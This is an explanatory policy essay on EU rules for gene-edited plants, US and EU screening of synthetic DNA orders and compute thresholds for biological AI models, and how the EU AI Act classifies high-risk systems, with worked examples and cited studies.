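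Her second tomato has the same three changes plus a fourth, a 21-nucleotide sequence that she designed and inserted next to a gene to make that gene more active. The sequence does not occur in tomatoes or their relatives. This tomato is NGT-2, so it needs a full application, a risk assessment and a GMO label. If she can shorten the insertion to 20 nucleotides and it still works, the tomato will qualify as NGT-1.

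### What the limit of 20 measures

The Commission based its limits on the kinds and numbers of changes that occur in nature and in conventional breeding. It reasoned that plants within that range are equivalent to conventional ones, so their risks are comparable. Nobody involved seems to believe that a plant becomes dangerous once a change exceeds 20 nucleotides.

France's food and environmental safety agency, ANSES (2023), objected in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* that the criteria ignore changes in what a plant does, and that risks to health and the environment "cannot be ruled out". It also noted that the proposal didn't define the conventional plant to be used for comparison. Inf'OGM quotes the agency as finding that nobody had shown the 20-nucleotide limit to be particularly relevant to equivalence.

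The European Parliament asked EFSA for its view. Mullins and colleagues, who wrote the reply for EFSA's expert panel, agreed that the effects of a change cannot be predicted from its size, but added that this is equally true of changes in conventional breeding. They explained that the criteria "are not meant to define levels of risk". They called the limit of 20 changes a conservative risk-management decision, since maize naturally gains that many mutations in a generation.

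That figure comes from the top of the range they cite, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ mutations per generation, presumably for each nucleotide. At the bottom of the range, maize would gain one mutation every three to five generations. Plants with smaller genomes gain fewer mutations at the same rate, which is why ANSES wanted limits that depend on genome size. The final law adjusts for the number of chromosome sets but not for their length. Onions and tomatoes both have two sets, so they have the same limit, although the onion's genome is more than 15 times as long. Still, mutations accumulate over many generations of breeding, so 20 is not excessive for most crops.

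Like Gryphon Scientific's comparison of modified viruses with natural ones, EFSA's argument doesn't require an estimate of the probability of harm, only a reason to think that edited plants are no worse than conventional ones. The argument is weakest where it infers similar risk from similar amounts of change. Natural mutations often insert short stretches of DNA, but there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 nucleotides, and a scientist editing a plant can choose exactly which one to insert.

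*Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?* (Bohle, Schneider et al., 2024) gives an example from a patent. Plants make short molecules called microRNAs, which switch genes off. By changing 20 nucleotides in one maize microRNA gene, a developer could make the molecule switch off a vital gene in the European corn borer. Caterpillars that ate the maize would probably die, and other insects might too. Under the Commission's original proposal, this maize would have been in category 1. The exclusion of plants that make a "known insecticidal substance" may now keep it out of that category, but a company could argue that a newly designed RNA is not a known substance.

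*The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* (2025) adds that the location of a change matters at least as much as its type and size. In soybean and rapeseed, for example, herbicide tolerance mostly comes from changing a single DNA letter in the right gene. Counting changes alone would always put such plants in the lax tier, so lawmakers had to exclude them by name. They acknowledged in the preamble that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause problems "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a breeder who produces the same tolerance with an exempt older method still avoids the GMO rules. The new system is therefore only partly product-based, because a plant's treatment depends mostly on its DNA only after the breeding technique has brought it under the system.

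### How far the safety record reaches

Supporters of the reform can draw on experience with transgenic crops, which farmers have grown on a large scale since the mid-1990s. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 publications in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the transgenic crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. If inserting whole genes from bacteria has not made food dangerous, changing a few letters of a plant's own DNA seems unlikely to. EFSA's panel concluded that editing causes fewer unintended mutations than random mutagenesis, and found no hazards beyond those of conventional breeding. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a review since revised to cover the new law, repeat a comparison of CRISPR to a scalpel and transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer.

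The transgenic record is limited in two ways, though. Developers mostly used transgenesis for two traits, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. Bohle and colleagues, who work at Germany's nature conservation agency, found likely NGT-1 plants from 26 species in the development pipeline, including wild grasses and trees. The transgenic crops on sale had also generally passed some official review, so their record cannot show what happens when nobody reviews a plant first.

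Random mutagenesis is a better test, because breeders have released its products for decades without any GMO risk assessment. The French court that referred the 2018 case accepted that the older methods had created no identified risks to health or the environment. Nobody had to look for slow or subtle harms, so some could have gone unnoticed. But if the method often produced poisonous crops or invasive weeds, people would have noticed by now. This record is reasonable evidence for relaxing the rules on small edits in familiar food plants, but weaker evidence for relaxing them on a drought-tolerant wild tree.

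Bohle and colleagues worry about such plants. Their sample includes a potentially invasive tree tobacco that copes better with drought and might spread into places that used to be too dry for it. It also includes rapeseed with tougher pods, which could disrupt seed dispersal if it crossed with wild relatives. They conclude that such plants can be as risky as other GMOs. EFSA could accept this and still reply that a conventional breeder might produce the same plants without any assessment. The two agencies apply different standards, and lawmakers could not choose between those standards by collecting more data on tree tobacco.

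### What the old rules cost and prevented

Europe's farmers grow only one transgenic crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and mostly in Spain. Low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize made with the new techniques are on sale or in advanced development elsewhere. The delay surely did some harm, but it is hard to tell how much of that harm to blame on risk assessment. Many EU governments banned GMO cultivation outright, and shoppers' dislike of GMOs would have discouraged some companies anyway.

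The lost benefits may also be smaller than claimed. Bohle and colleagues classified 80 plants under development as probable NGT-1 plants under the 2023 proposal. The largest group, 34 plants, had traits aimed at consumers, such as fruit that does not turn brown. Thirteen resisted diseases or pests, which could reduce pesticide use, and only five tolerated stresses such as drought.

What the rules prevented is even less certain. The clearest candidate is the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds, which the US committee called a major agricultural problem. European farmers might have had more of these weeds if they had planted the same crops. Beyond that, nobody can identify a disaster that authorisation averted. Because Europe grew almost none of these crops, it has little evidence of whether they were harmless or the rules kept harmful ones off the market.

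### Who would notice a mistake

Most edited plants will probably be in category 1 (NGT-1). Of the 85 plants that the proposal covered and that Bohle and colleagues could classify, 80 (94 per cent) were in category 1. Seven of the 80 tolerated herbicides, so the final law would move them to category 2. If nothing else changed, category 1's share would fall to about 86 per cent.

Developers of NGT-1 plants will have no duty under GMO law to monitor them. Seed will carry an "NGT-1" label and an identification number, and a public database will list every approved plant, so a breeder or farmer can trace a problem in the field. Food will carry no such label, so if an edited wheat caused a mild allergy in one person in 5,000, patients and doctors would have no easy way to connect the cases.

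Bohle and colleagues objected that the original proposal included no way to withdraw a plant's status if the plant proved hazardous. The European Parliament and Council answer in the preamble to the final law that authorities can still use emergency powers under ordinary food and seed law, and that food with a significantly changed composition needs a separate safety assessment as a "novel food". However, authorities can use the emergency powers only after somebody suspects a harm.

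Even for NGT-2 plants, an authority can waive monitoring, based partly on the risk assessment. This saves money when a plant is well understood, but it also makes monitoring less useful for its original purpose of finding what the assessment missed.

The Commission must set up its own monitoring programme by July 2028. Its first report is due three to seven years after the first approval, and a full evaluation two to three years after that. If the first approval comes in late 2028, the evaluation will begin between 2033 and 2038. In the meantime, the Commission can change the NGT-1 criteria by itself, but only when new science shows that they no longer match what happens in nature or conventional breeding. Evidence that an NGT-1 plant had caused harm would not be enough, so lowering the limit of 20 for that reason would take a new law.

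## DNA synthesis orders and AI models for biology

From 2028 the European Food Safety Authority will use an edited plant's DNA data to decide whether it qualifies for the laxer tier. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already make a similar judgement many times a day, mostly with software, before they ship an order. A scientist who wants a particular gene can now get it without having to extract it from an organism. She downloads its sequence or designs a new one, sends the file to a supplier, and receives the molecule a few days later. One supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ships about 90,000 short custom pieces of DNA a day (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026, *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*).

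### Where a design becomes a molecule

In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that the result was not scientifically surprising, since other researchers had made infectious copies of the virus's genome two decades earlier. It changed the policy debate because governments had controlled dangerous viruses mainly by controlling who held samples, and the scientists had not needed a sample. Four years later a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy 78 of the smallpox genome's about 185,000 letters and had them delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the purchase showed how little some suppliers checked.

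The US biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, recommended in December 2006 that the government set common screening standards and tie federal funding to the use of suppliers that met them. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 but did not try to impose the funding condition until 2024.

DNA orders are a practical place to intervene because they pass through a company that knows the customer's name, address and bank details, whereas people can copy a sequence or run a design program in private. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for catching misuse, even as AI begins to help with nearly every other step.

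Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a given order is to be part of a plan to make a weapon, but a supplier can screen the order without one. Officials still have to judge whether attacks are likely enough to justify the cost of screening. For longer pieces of DNA, that cost is about $15 an order, so screening would be worthwhile even if they overestimated that likelihood by a wide margin.

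Screening also uses the customer's identity as a proxy for risk, which biosafety levels and crop rules do not. A supplier may sell a stretch of Ebola virus DNA to a vaccine laboratory but refuse it to a customer who can't explain what it is for, because the likely use differs even though the hazard is the same.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders of 200 nucleotides or more, with the threshold falling to 50 in October 2026. President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous pathogen research told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

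The replacement, known as NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026 and comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To be certified, a supplier must:

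- run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines let customers make DNA without placing an order that a supplier would see. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

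NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test suppliers and software by posing as an adversary. Under the older arrangements, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, the bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

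The penalties are much the same as those in the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

All these penalties depend on federal money, so the policy doesn't bind a privately funded laboratory or a hobbyist. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but NTI finds nothing that requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Federal money supports an estimated 75 per cent of US life sciences research, and American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If federally funded buyers also placed three-quarters of American orders, the policy would directly cover about 23 to 30 per cent of the world market. The share is probably lower, because drug companies are among the biggest customers.

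Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who also criticised the July policy, is concerned about two other gaps. The rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use. Scientists can also alter an organism in many ways that require no synthetic genes. 王 reports that Gronvall supports screening but sees it as one tool among several, and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

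### Why the line is at 50

The threshold of 50 nucleotides, like the EU's limit of 20 for edited plants, does not mark the point where DNA becomes dangerous. Cerles and her co-authors at the consultancy Deloitte drew up three tiers for synthetic DNA and RNA and refined them with eight specialists from universities, industry and non-profit groups.

| Product | Under 30 nucleotides | 30 to 49 | 50 or more |
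|---|---|---|---|
| Made to a customer's design | Low | Intermediate or uncertain | High |
| From stock, derived from potential pandemic viruses or other tightly regulated viruses | Low | Intermediate or uncertain | High |
| From stock, any other source | Low | Low | Low |
| Made to order, but already part of another product, such as a vaccine or a cell line | Low | Low | Intermediate or uncertain |

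The second row would be new, because screening guidance has mostly not covered repositories that store and share DNA or academics who mail samples to one another. But both may hold long pieces of the same viruses that commercial suppliers have to check for.

The middle tier holds products for which the specialists could support neither mandatory screening nor an exemption. Cerles and colleagues want more research before anyone classifies these products permanently. In most risk-based systems, by contrast, "medium" means that somebody has judged the risk to be moderate. Acknowledging the uncertainty is more honest than inventing a moderate score, but a regulator must still decide what a supplier should do with a 40-nucleotide order in the meantime.

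The specialists settled on a threshold of 50 largely because of what software can recognise and what suppliers can afford. Shorter sequences trigger more false alarms because they turn up by chance in many organisms. Even 50 can be too few to separate close relatives, and one specialist thought that telling seasonal flu from the 1918 pandemic strain could take about 100. A threshold of 30 would also catch many primers, the short pieces that laboratories use by the million to copy and read DNA. If each of Integrated DNA Technologies' 90,000 daily pieces were a separate order and cost $15 to screen, the company would pay about $490 million a year. The actual cost would be much lower because customers usually order many pieces together, but the extra screening would add very little safety.

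Even good screening software produces many false alarms. In a recent comparison of six leading tools, most detected more than 95 per cent of sequences of concern and classified about 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, ten of which contain a sequence of concern, and its software catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the rest. It will flag nine or ten of the ten, along with about 3,000 harmless orders. Nearly all of the nine or ten will also come from legitimate researchers. The error rate may be lower on everyday orders than on a test set, but someone still has to investigate every flag, so suppliers worry more about the cost of follow-up than about the software.

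### Closing the gap for private buyers

The White House can attach conditions to its own grants, but binding private buyers and sellers across the market takes an act of Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesizers to people in the United States, including foreign companies. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them at least every two years.

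Several of the bill's provisions allow for errors in judging risk. Commerce would keep a list of sequences of concern and could quickly add new ones provisionally. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. Suppliers could share information about suspicious orders through a system that protects customers' designs, making it possible to spot patterns that no single company would see. To limit unnecessary checks, the bill would also exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and allow quicker review for universities with good records.

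Members of the House introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", whereas S. 3741 covers only companies that sell to people in the United States, which would exclude an American firm that sold only abroad. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to merge them into one that also covers sales to foreign customers, and to pass it early in the next Congress. In July 2026 the House passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards.

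| Measure | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Five years without new funding, plus possible fraud liability | Full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Everyone selling to people in the United States | $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for companies | Introduced January 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | Everyone selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5 per cent of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
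| UK guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | Published October 2024 |

The European proposal would allow much larger penalties for large companies than the Senate bill would. The maximum penalties are the same for a company with annual revenue of $15 million, but for one with revenue of $400 million the European maximum is $20 million. National authorities in the EU would audit suppliers according to risk, much as Hampton recommended for British shops.

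Industries rarely ask for rules like these, but the Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the Senate bill's supporters. Companies that already pay for screening would like their competitors to pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins also raise the possibility that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily and might shape the rules to suit themselves.

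Even with an American law, many suppliers would go unchecked. Cerles and her co-authors cite an estimate that only 15 per cent of suppliers worldwide screen orders for sequences of concern. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened must be much higher, because most of the biggest companies screen, including China's BGI, although China has no national screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there.

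Monrad, Janika and Tessa, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). If the second figure refers only to suppliers that screen, at least 72 per cent of all suppliers would screen orders and recognise those sequences. They also want to keep it hard to find out which companies might let an order through, because attackers do not choose suppliers at random.

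### Known sequences and new designs

Most screening software divides an order into short overlapping stretches, looks for the closest matches in databases of known sequences, and flags the order if the best match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin. It therefore uses similarity to something dangerous as a proxy for danger, and can flag harmless orders or miss dangerous ones.

In 2004, the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. That arguably included vaccinia, the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accessories to a crime carrying at least 25 years in prison, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended repealing the law.

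Screening tools can miss a harmful protein if its sequence is new. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with rather different sequences can have similar shapes and do the same job. This is a modest problem for natural proteins, because related ones usually have similar sequences. But AI design tools can produce proteins that have no close relative in any database. Research published in *Science* in 2025 found gaps in how screening tools handled some AI-designed proteins, and developers updated the tools.

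The overall detection rate therefore depends on what people order. Suppose software catches 95 per cent of known sequences of concern but only half of new designs with the same function. If 1 per cent of dangerous orders are new designs, it misses about 5 per cent of all dangerous orders. If 40 per cent are new designs, it misses 23 per cent, although it would still score 95 per cent on a test of known sequences.

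Synthetic cells, which scientists assemble from biological parts, have no obvious entry on a control list. They range from simple mixtures that cannot reproduce to cells with whole genomes. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that rules based on sequences and organisms suit them poorly, and that reviewers should look at what a system does and where people will use it.

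In 2006, NSABB found no consensus even on how to define the sequences that belonged to dangerous agents, and it recommended exploring a function-based approach. Twenty years later, S. 3741 would have NIST research and prototype "sequence-to-function models" to supplement the list. The slow progress is understandable because screening by function would need at least three things that screening by comparison does not.

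Officials would first have to define the functions they care about. "Toxic to human cells" is fairly clear, but "helps a virus spread" is ambiguous because the same protein may do this in one virus and nothing in another, and a supplier usually sees only the fragment ordered. The software would then need enough laboratory measurements to learn how sequence relates to function. These are plentiful for a few well-studied protein families and scarce elsewhere.

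The third need, and perhaps the hardest to meet, is a way to test the predictions. To find out whether software recognises dangerous sequences that nobody has seen before, researchers need examples with known answers. They can only be sure that a new sequence is dangerous by making and testing it, which for a pathogen could count as prohibited research. They can use mild toxins and harmless proteins as stand-ins, but the software's accuracy on these may not carry over to more dangerous sequences. A highly accurate predictor would also be a sensitive tool, which is a reason to keep it with NIST and a few verified screeners.

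Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic. They think that NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screening tool can detect, offer a way to keep up with AI, and that standards based on function inherently go out of date less easily than a fixed list. They are probably right about the direction, but for the next few years screening will likely still rely on a list, supplemented by predictions of function, and customer checks will have to make up for some of what the software misses.

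### Compute as a trigger for biological models

Regulators could instead act earlier, on the AI models that produce the designs. A biological AI model learns from DNA, proteins or other biological data much as a language model learns from text. It can then predict a mutation's effects or propose a new sequence. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues reported using such models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked.

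President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological models are much smaller than the leading language models, so the general threshold would have missed them all. Developers had to describe their security measures and safety test results, but the order banned nothing. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Commerce Department defined better ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before that happened.

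The lower threshold had an odd gap. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations on data that was 60 per cent DNA had to be reported, but adding enough text to reduce the share of DNA to 40 per cent removed that requirement, even though the amount of DNA stayed the same.

The larger problem is that the amount of computation used to train a biological model is a poor guide to what it has learned. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, some 20 times the threshold. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how such viruses behave. A much smaller model trained only on detailed measurements of human viruses could be far more worrying and would have fallen below the threshold.

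The 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research does not fill the gap, because it exempts purely computational work. A team may use a computer to design a virus that the policy would forbid it to make with federal money. The exemption fits the view that a design does no harm until someone builds it, but it also means that officials may not learn of a design until they handle a flagged DNA order.

### Rating tools and grading data

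For their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, grouped tools by function, such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens, and assessed 57 of the most advanced for abilities that could help someone cause harm. They put 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of those were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

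Regulators can use this capability proxy to decide which tools to examine first, and it suggests that a strict tier could exclude most tools. But the ratings describe only hazard, and do not estimate how often people would try to misuse a tool or how far they would get in the laboratory. The sample consisted of leading tools, so the 23 per cent figure does not represent all biological software, most of which is presumably less capable. An index also goes out of date quickly when new models appear every month.

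Other researchers, writing in *Science* in 2026, proposed applying the tiers to training data. Their "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on biosafety levels, would keep most biological data open. Tighter controls would apply to a small part, above all new measurements that link changes in a pathogen's genes to dangerous properties such as how easily it spreads.

Evo 2 is some evidence that restricting data could work, since a model without the relevant data did badly at the relevant tasks. Such measurements are also expensive and come from few laboratories, so there are fewer places to control than there are copies of a model. Restrictions would burden people who need the same data for good reasons, such as vaccine designers, who would have to apply for access. No one can withdraw data that thousands of researchers have already downloaded. The people setting the restriction levels would also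 have to guess which kinds of data will turn out to matter, much as the molecular biologists at Asilomar guessed which DNA was dangerous, and experiments like feeding bacteria to mice would be less likely to settle the question.

### Models or molecules

Those who favour control at the physical step can point to the 300 virus designs. Even skilled scientists with a good model had to order, build and test DNA, and about 95 per cent of their designs failed. A check on orders applies whether a person or a program wrote the sequence, and it leaves researchers free to use any model. More than one administration and both parties have supported such checks. An *Open Letter* published by GEN (2026) and signed by life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

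The argument for separate tiers starts from the fact that screening relies on recognising a sequence, while design tools are steadily reducing how much a dangerous sequence has to look like a known one. The models that most need controlling are the ones that make screening less reliable, so it would be a mistake to multiply the success rates of screening and model controls as if they were independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and calls the US system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

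On present evidence, checks on DNA synthesis orders deserve priority over rules for AI models. Regulators know what to check in an order, the cost is small, and mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A strict tier for models would rest on expert scores that nobody has tested against real misuse, and if officials set it by computation, they would probably catch the wrong models. These are reasons to start with synthesis orders, not to do nothing upstream, and few people working on the problem seem to favor doing nothing there. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), for instance, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis.

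The best reason to act on models now is that acting unnecessarily would do much less harm than acting too late. A screening company can add a sequence to its database the day after someone discovers it is dangerous, but a developer can't take back a published model. Open models therefore have to be tested before release, when the least is known about how people will use them. A short review of the few most capable tools, and some care over new data on how pathogens spread, would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

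## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act sorts most AI products by what their makers say they are for. A program that analyses documents can be high-risk if a company sells it for choosing job applicants, but almost unregulated if the company sells it for choosing advertising slogans. Sorting products this way takes less guesswork than testing a model before release, when developers have to guess what people will do with it. General-purpose models have separate rules, which rely partly on training compute.

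### Four tiers and two routes

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour and penalising them for it in unrelated matters | Nobody may sell or use it in the EU |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, finding tumours in medical scans | Checks before sale and duties afterwards |
| Transparency | Customer-service chatbots, image generators | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or marking synthetic content |
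| Low-risk | Spam filters | Almost nothing |

The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and it must also tell them that it is a machine.

A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices.

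The other route to high-risk status is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex names particular uses within each area, so a system is not on the list just because it is used in one of them. In education, for example, the list includes software that marks exams but not software that draws up school timetables.

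Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, may treat the system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job. Such jobs include performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, flagging departures from past decisions for a person to review, and preparing material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. Providers decide whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database.

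The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for errors and bias, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and write instructions for customers. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor, so most providers check their own compliance. Providers must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

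The European Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block either change.

### Classifying a CV-screening tool

*Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) turns the classification rules into a sequence of questions. Suppose a Dublin company sells a program that reads CVs, gives every applicant a score out of 100 and shows the employer the best 20.

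1. *Does the Act apply?* Yes. Employers in the EU will use the program, and no exclusion fits, such as those for military systems and scientific research.
2. *Is it an AI system?* Yes. It learned how to score applicants from past hiring decisions, and does not just follow rules that a person wrote.
3. *Is the practice prohibited?* No, although a version that read applicants' emotions from video interviews probably would be.
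4. *Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one?* No.
5. *Is the use in Annex III?* Yes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the recruitment uses that the annex covers, and they include filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
6. *Does the exemption apply?* No. Scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling.
7. *Are there transparency duties too?* Not unless the program also chats with applicants or generates text.

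The program is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter always makes the final choice. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under the Commission's draft guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the guidelines give tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as an example of high-risk systems.

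A program that only sorted the CVs into folders by vacancy could probably qualify for the exemption. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions classifying documents and reorganising information among the tasks that can qualify. However, an employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to build its own agent for sifting CVs would take on the duties of a provider.

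None of the seven questions is about how often the program makes mistakes or how many people it affects, so a tool that screens a million applicants a year is in the same tier as one a bakery uses to choose between twelve applicants.

### How well the categories sort

For *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tested the draft rules on 106 AI systems for ordinary business functions, such as purchasing and marketing. It classified 19 systems as high-risk (18 per cent) and 44 as low-risk (42 per cent), and found one that might be prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40 per cent). The high-risk share could therefore be from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

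The 18 per cent figure depends heavily on which systems were chosen. Nine of the ten human resources tools were high-risk. Without those ten tools, the share would have been 10 out of 96, or about 10 per cent, which is within the Commission's range.

The unclear cases are more worrying. Many came from terms that seem simple but are hard to apply. For example, it was unclear whether software that predicts when a lift will need repairs is a component of the lift if it runs on a computer elsewhere, or whether a bank that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police. appliedAI thought that companies in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk tier to be safe, although its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. The share of unclear cases may be lower now, because lawmakers have since changed the text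 and appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026) used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups from their websites. They could not place 69 of them (11 per cent). Of the other 559, 25 per cent were high-risk, 26 per cent had transparency duties and 48 per cent were low-risk. The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of the high-risk share does not hold for German startups, but its figures do not support this, because the Commission counted applications while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest product. The startups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. High-risk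 uses probably cluster in certain companies, so the true share of uses that are high-risk is probably between 7 and 25 per cent.

Schnitzer and colleagues studied how engineers and managers classify their own systems. All 78 participants worked for the same large company. Of the 67 who used an online tool on their own, 21 reported difficulties, and nine mentioned the question about product safety law, which requires knowledge of about 20 other EU laws. In an earlier round with 11 people, several made mistakes about the prohibited practices because they considered the risk that somebody might misuse the system, when they should have considered its intended purpose.

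These studies test whether people can apply the categories. They can't show whether high-risk systems do more harm than low-risk ones, because that would take records of harm from both tiers, and the Act doesn't require providers of low-risk systems to keep any.

Misclassifying a system in either direction could be expensive. A 2021 study for the Commission, quoted by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a much lower estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which seems to cover only the additional cost of certain systems. Even at the lower figures, treating all 42 systems whose classification appliedAI found unclear as high-risk would cost companies €1 million to €1.7 million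 in total, and much of that spending might be unnecessary.

### Ebers's case against the Act

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports regulating AI according to risk but argues that the Act does not truly do so. He says the Act does not weigh benefits against risks, bases its categories on little evidence, and fixes them in advance.

His example of a missing benefit comes from medicine. Some of the most accurate AI systems are so complex that nobody can fully explain their results. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it, but the AI Act has no such rule, so it is unclear whether a provider may give up some transparency for better accuracy. If an opaque system missed 2 per cent of tumours and an explainable one missed 5 per cent, requiring the explainable system would mean 30 more missed tumours for every 1,000 patients with a tumour.

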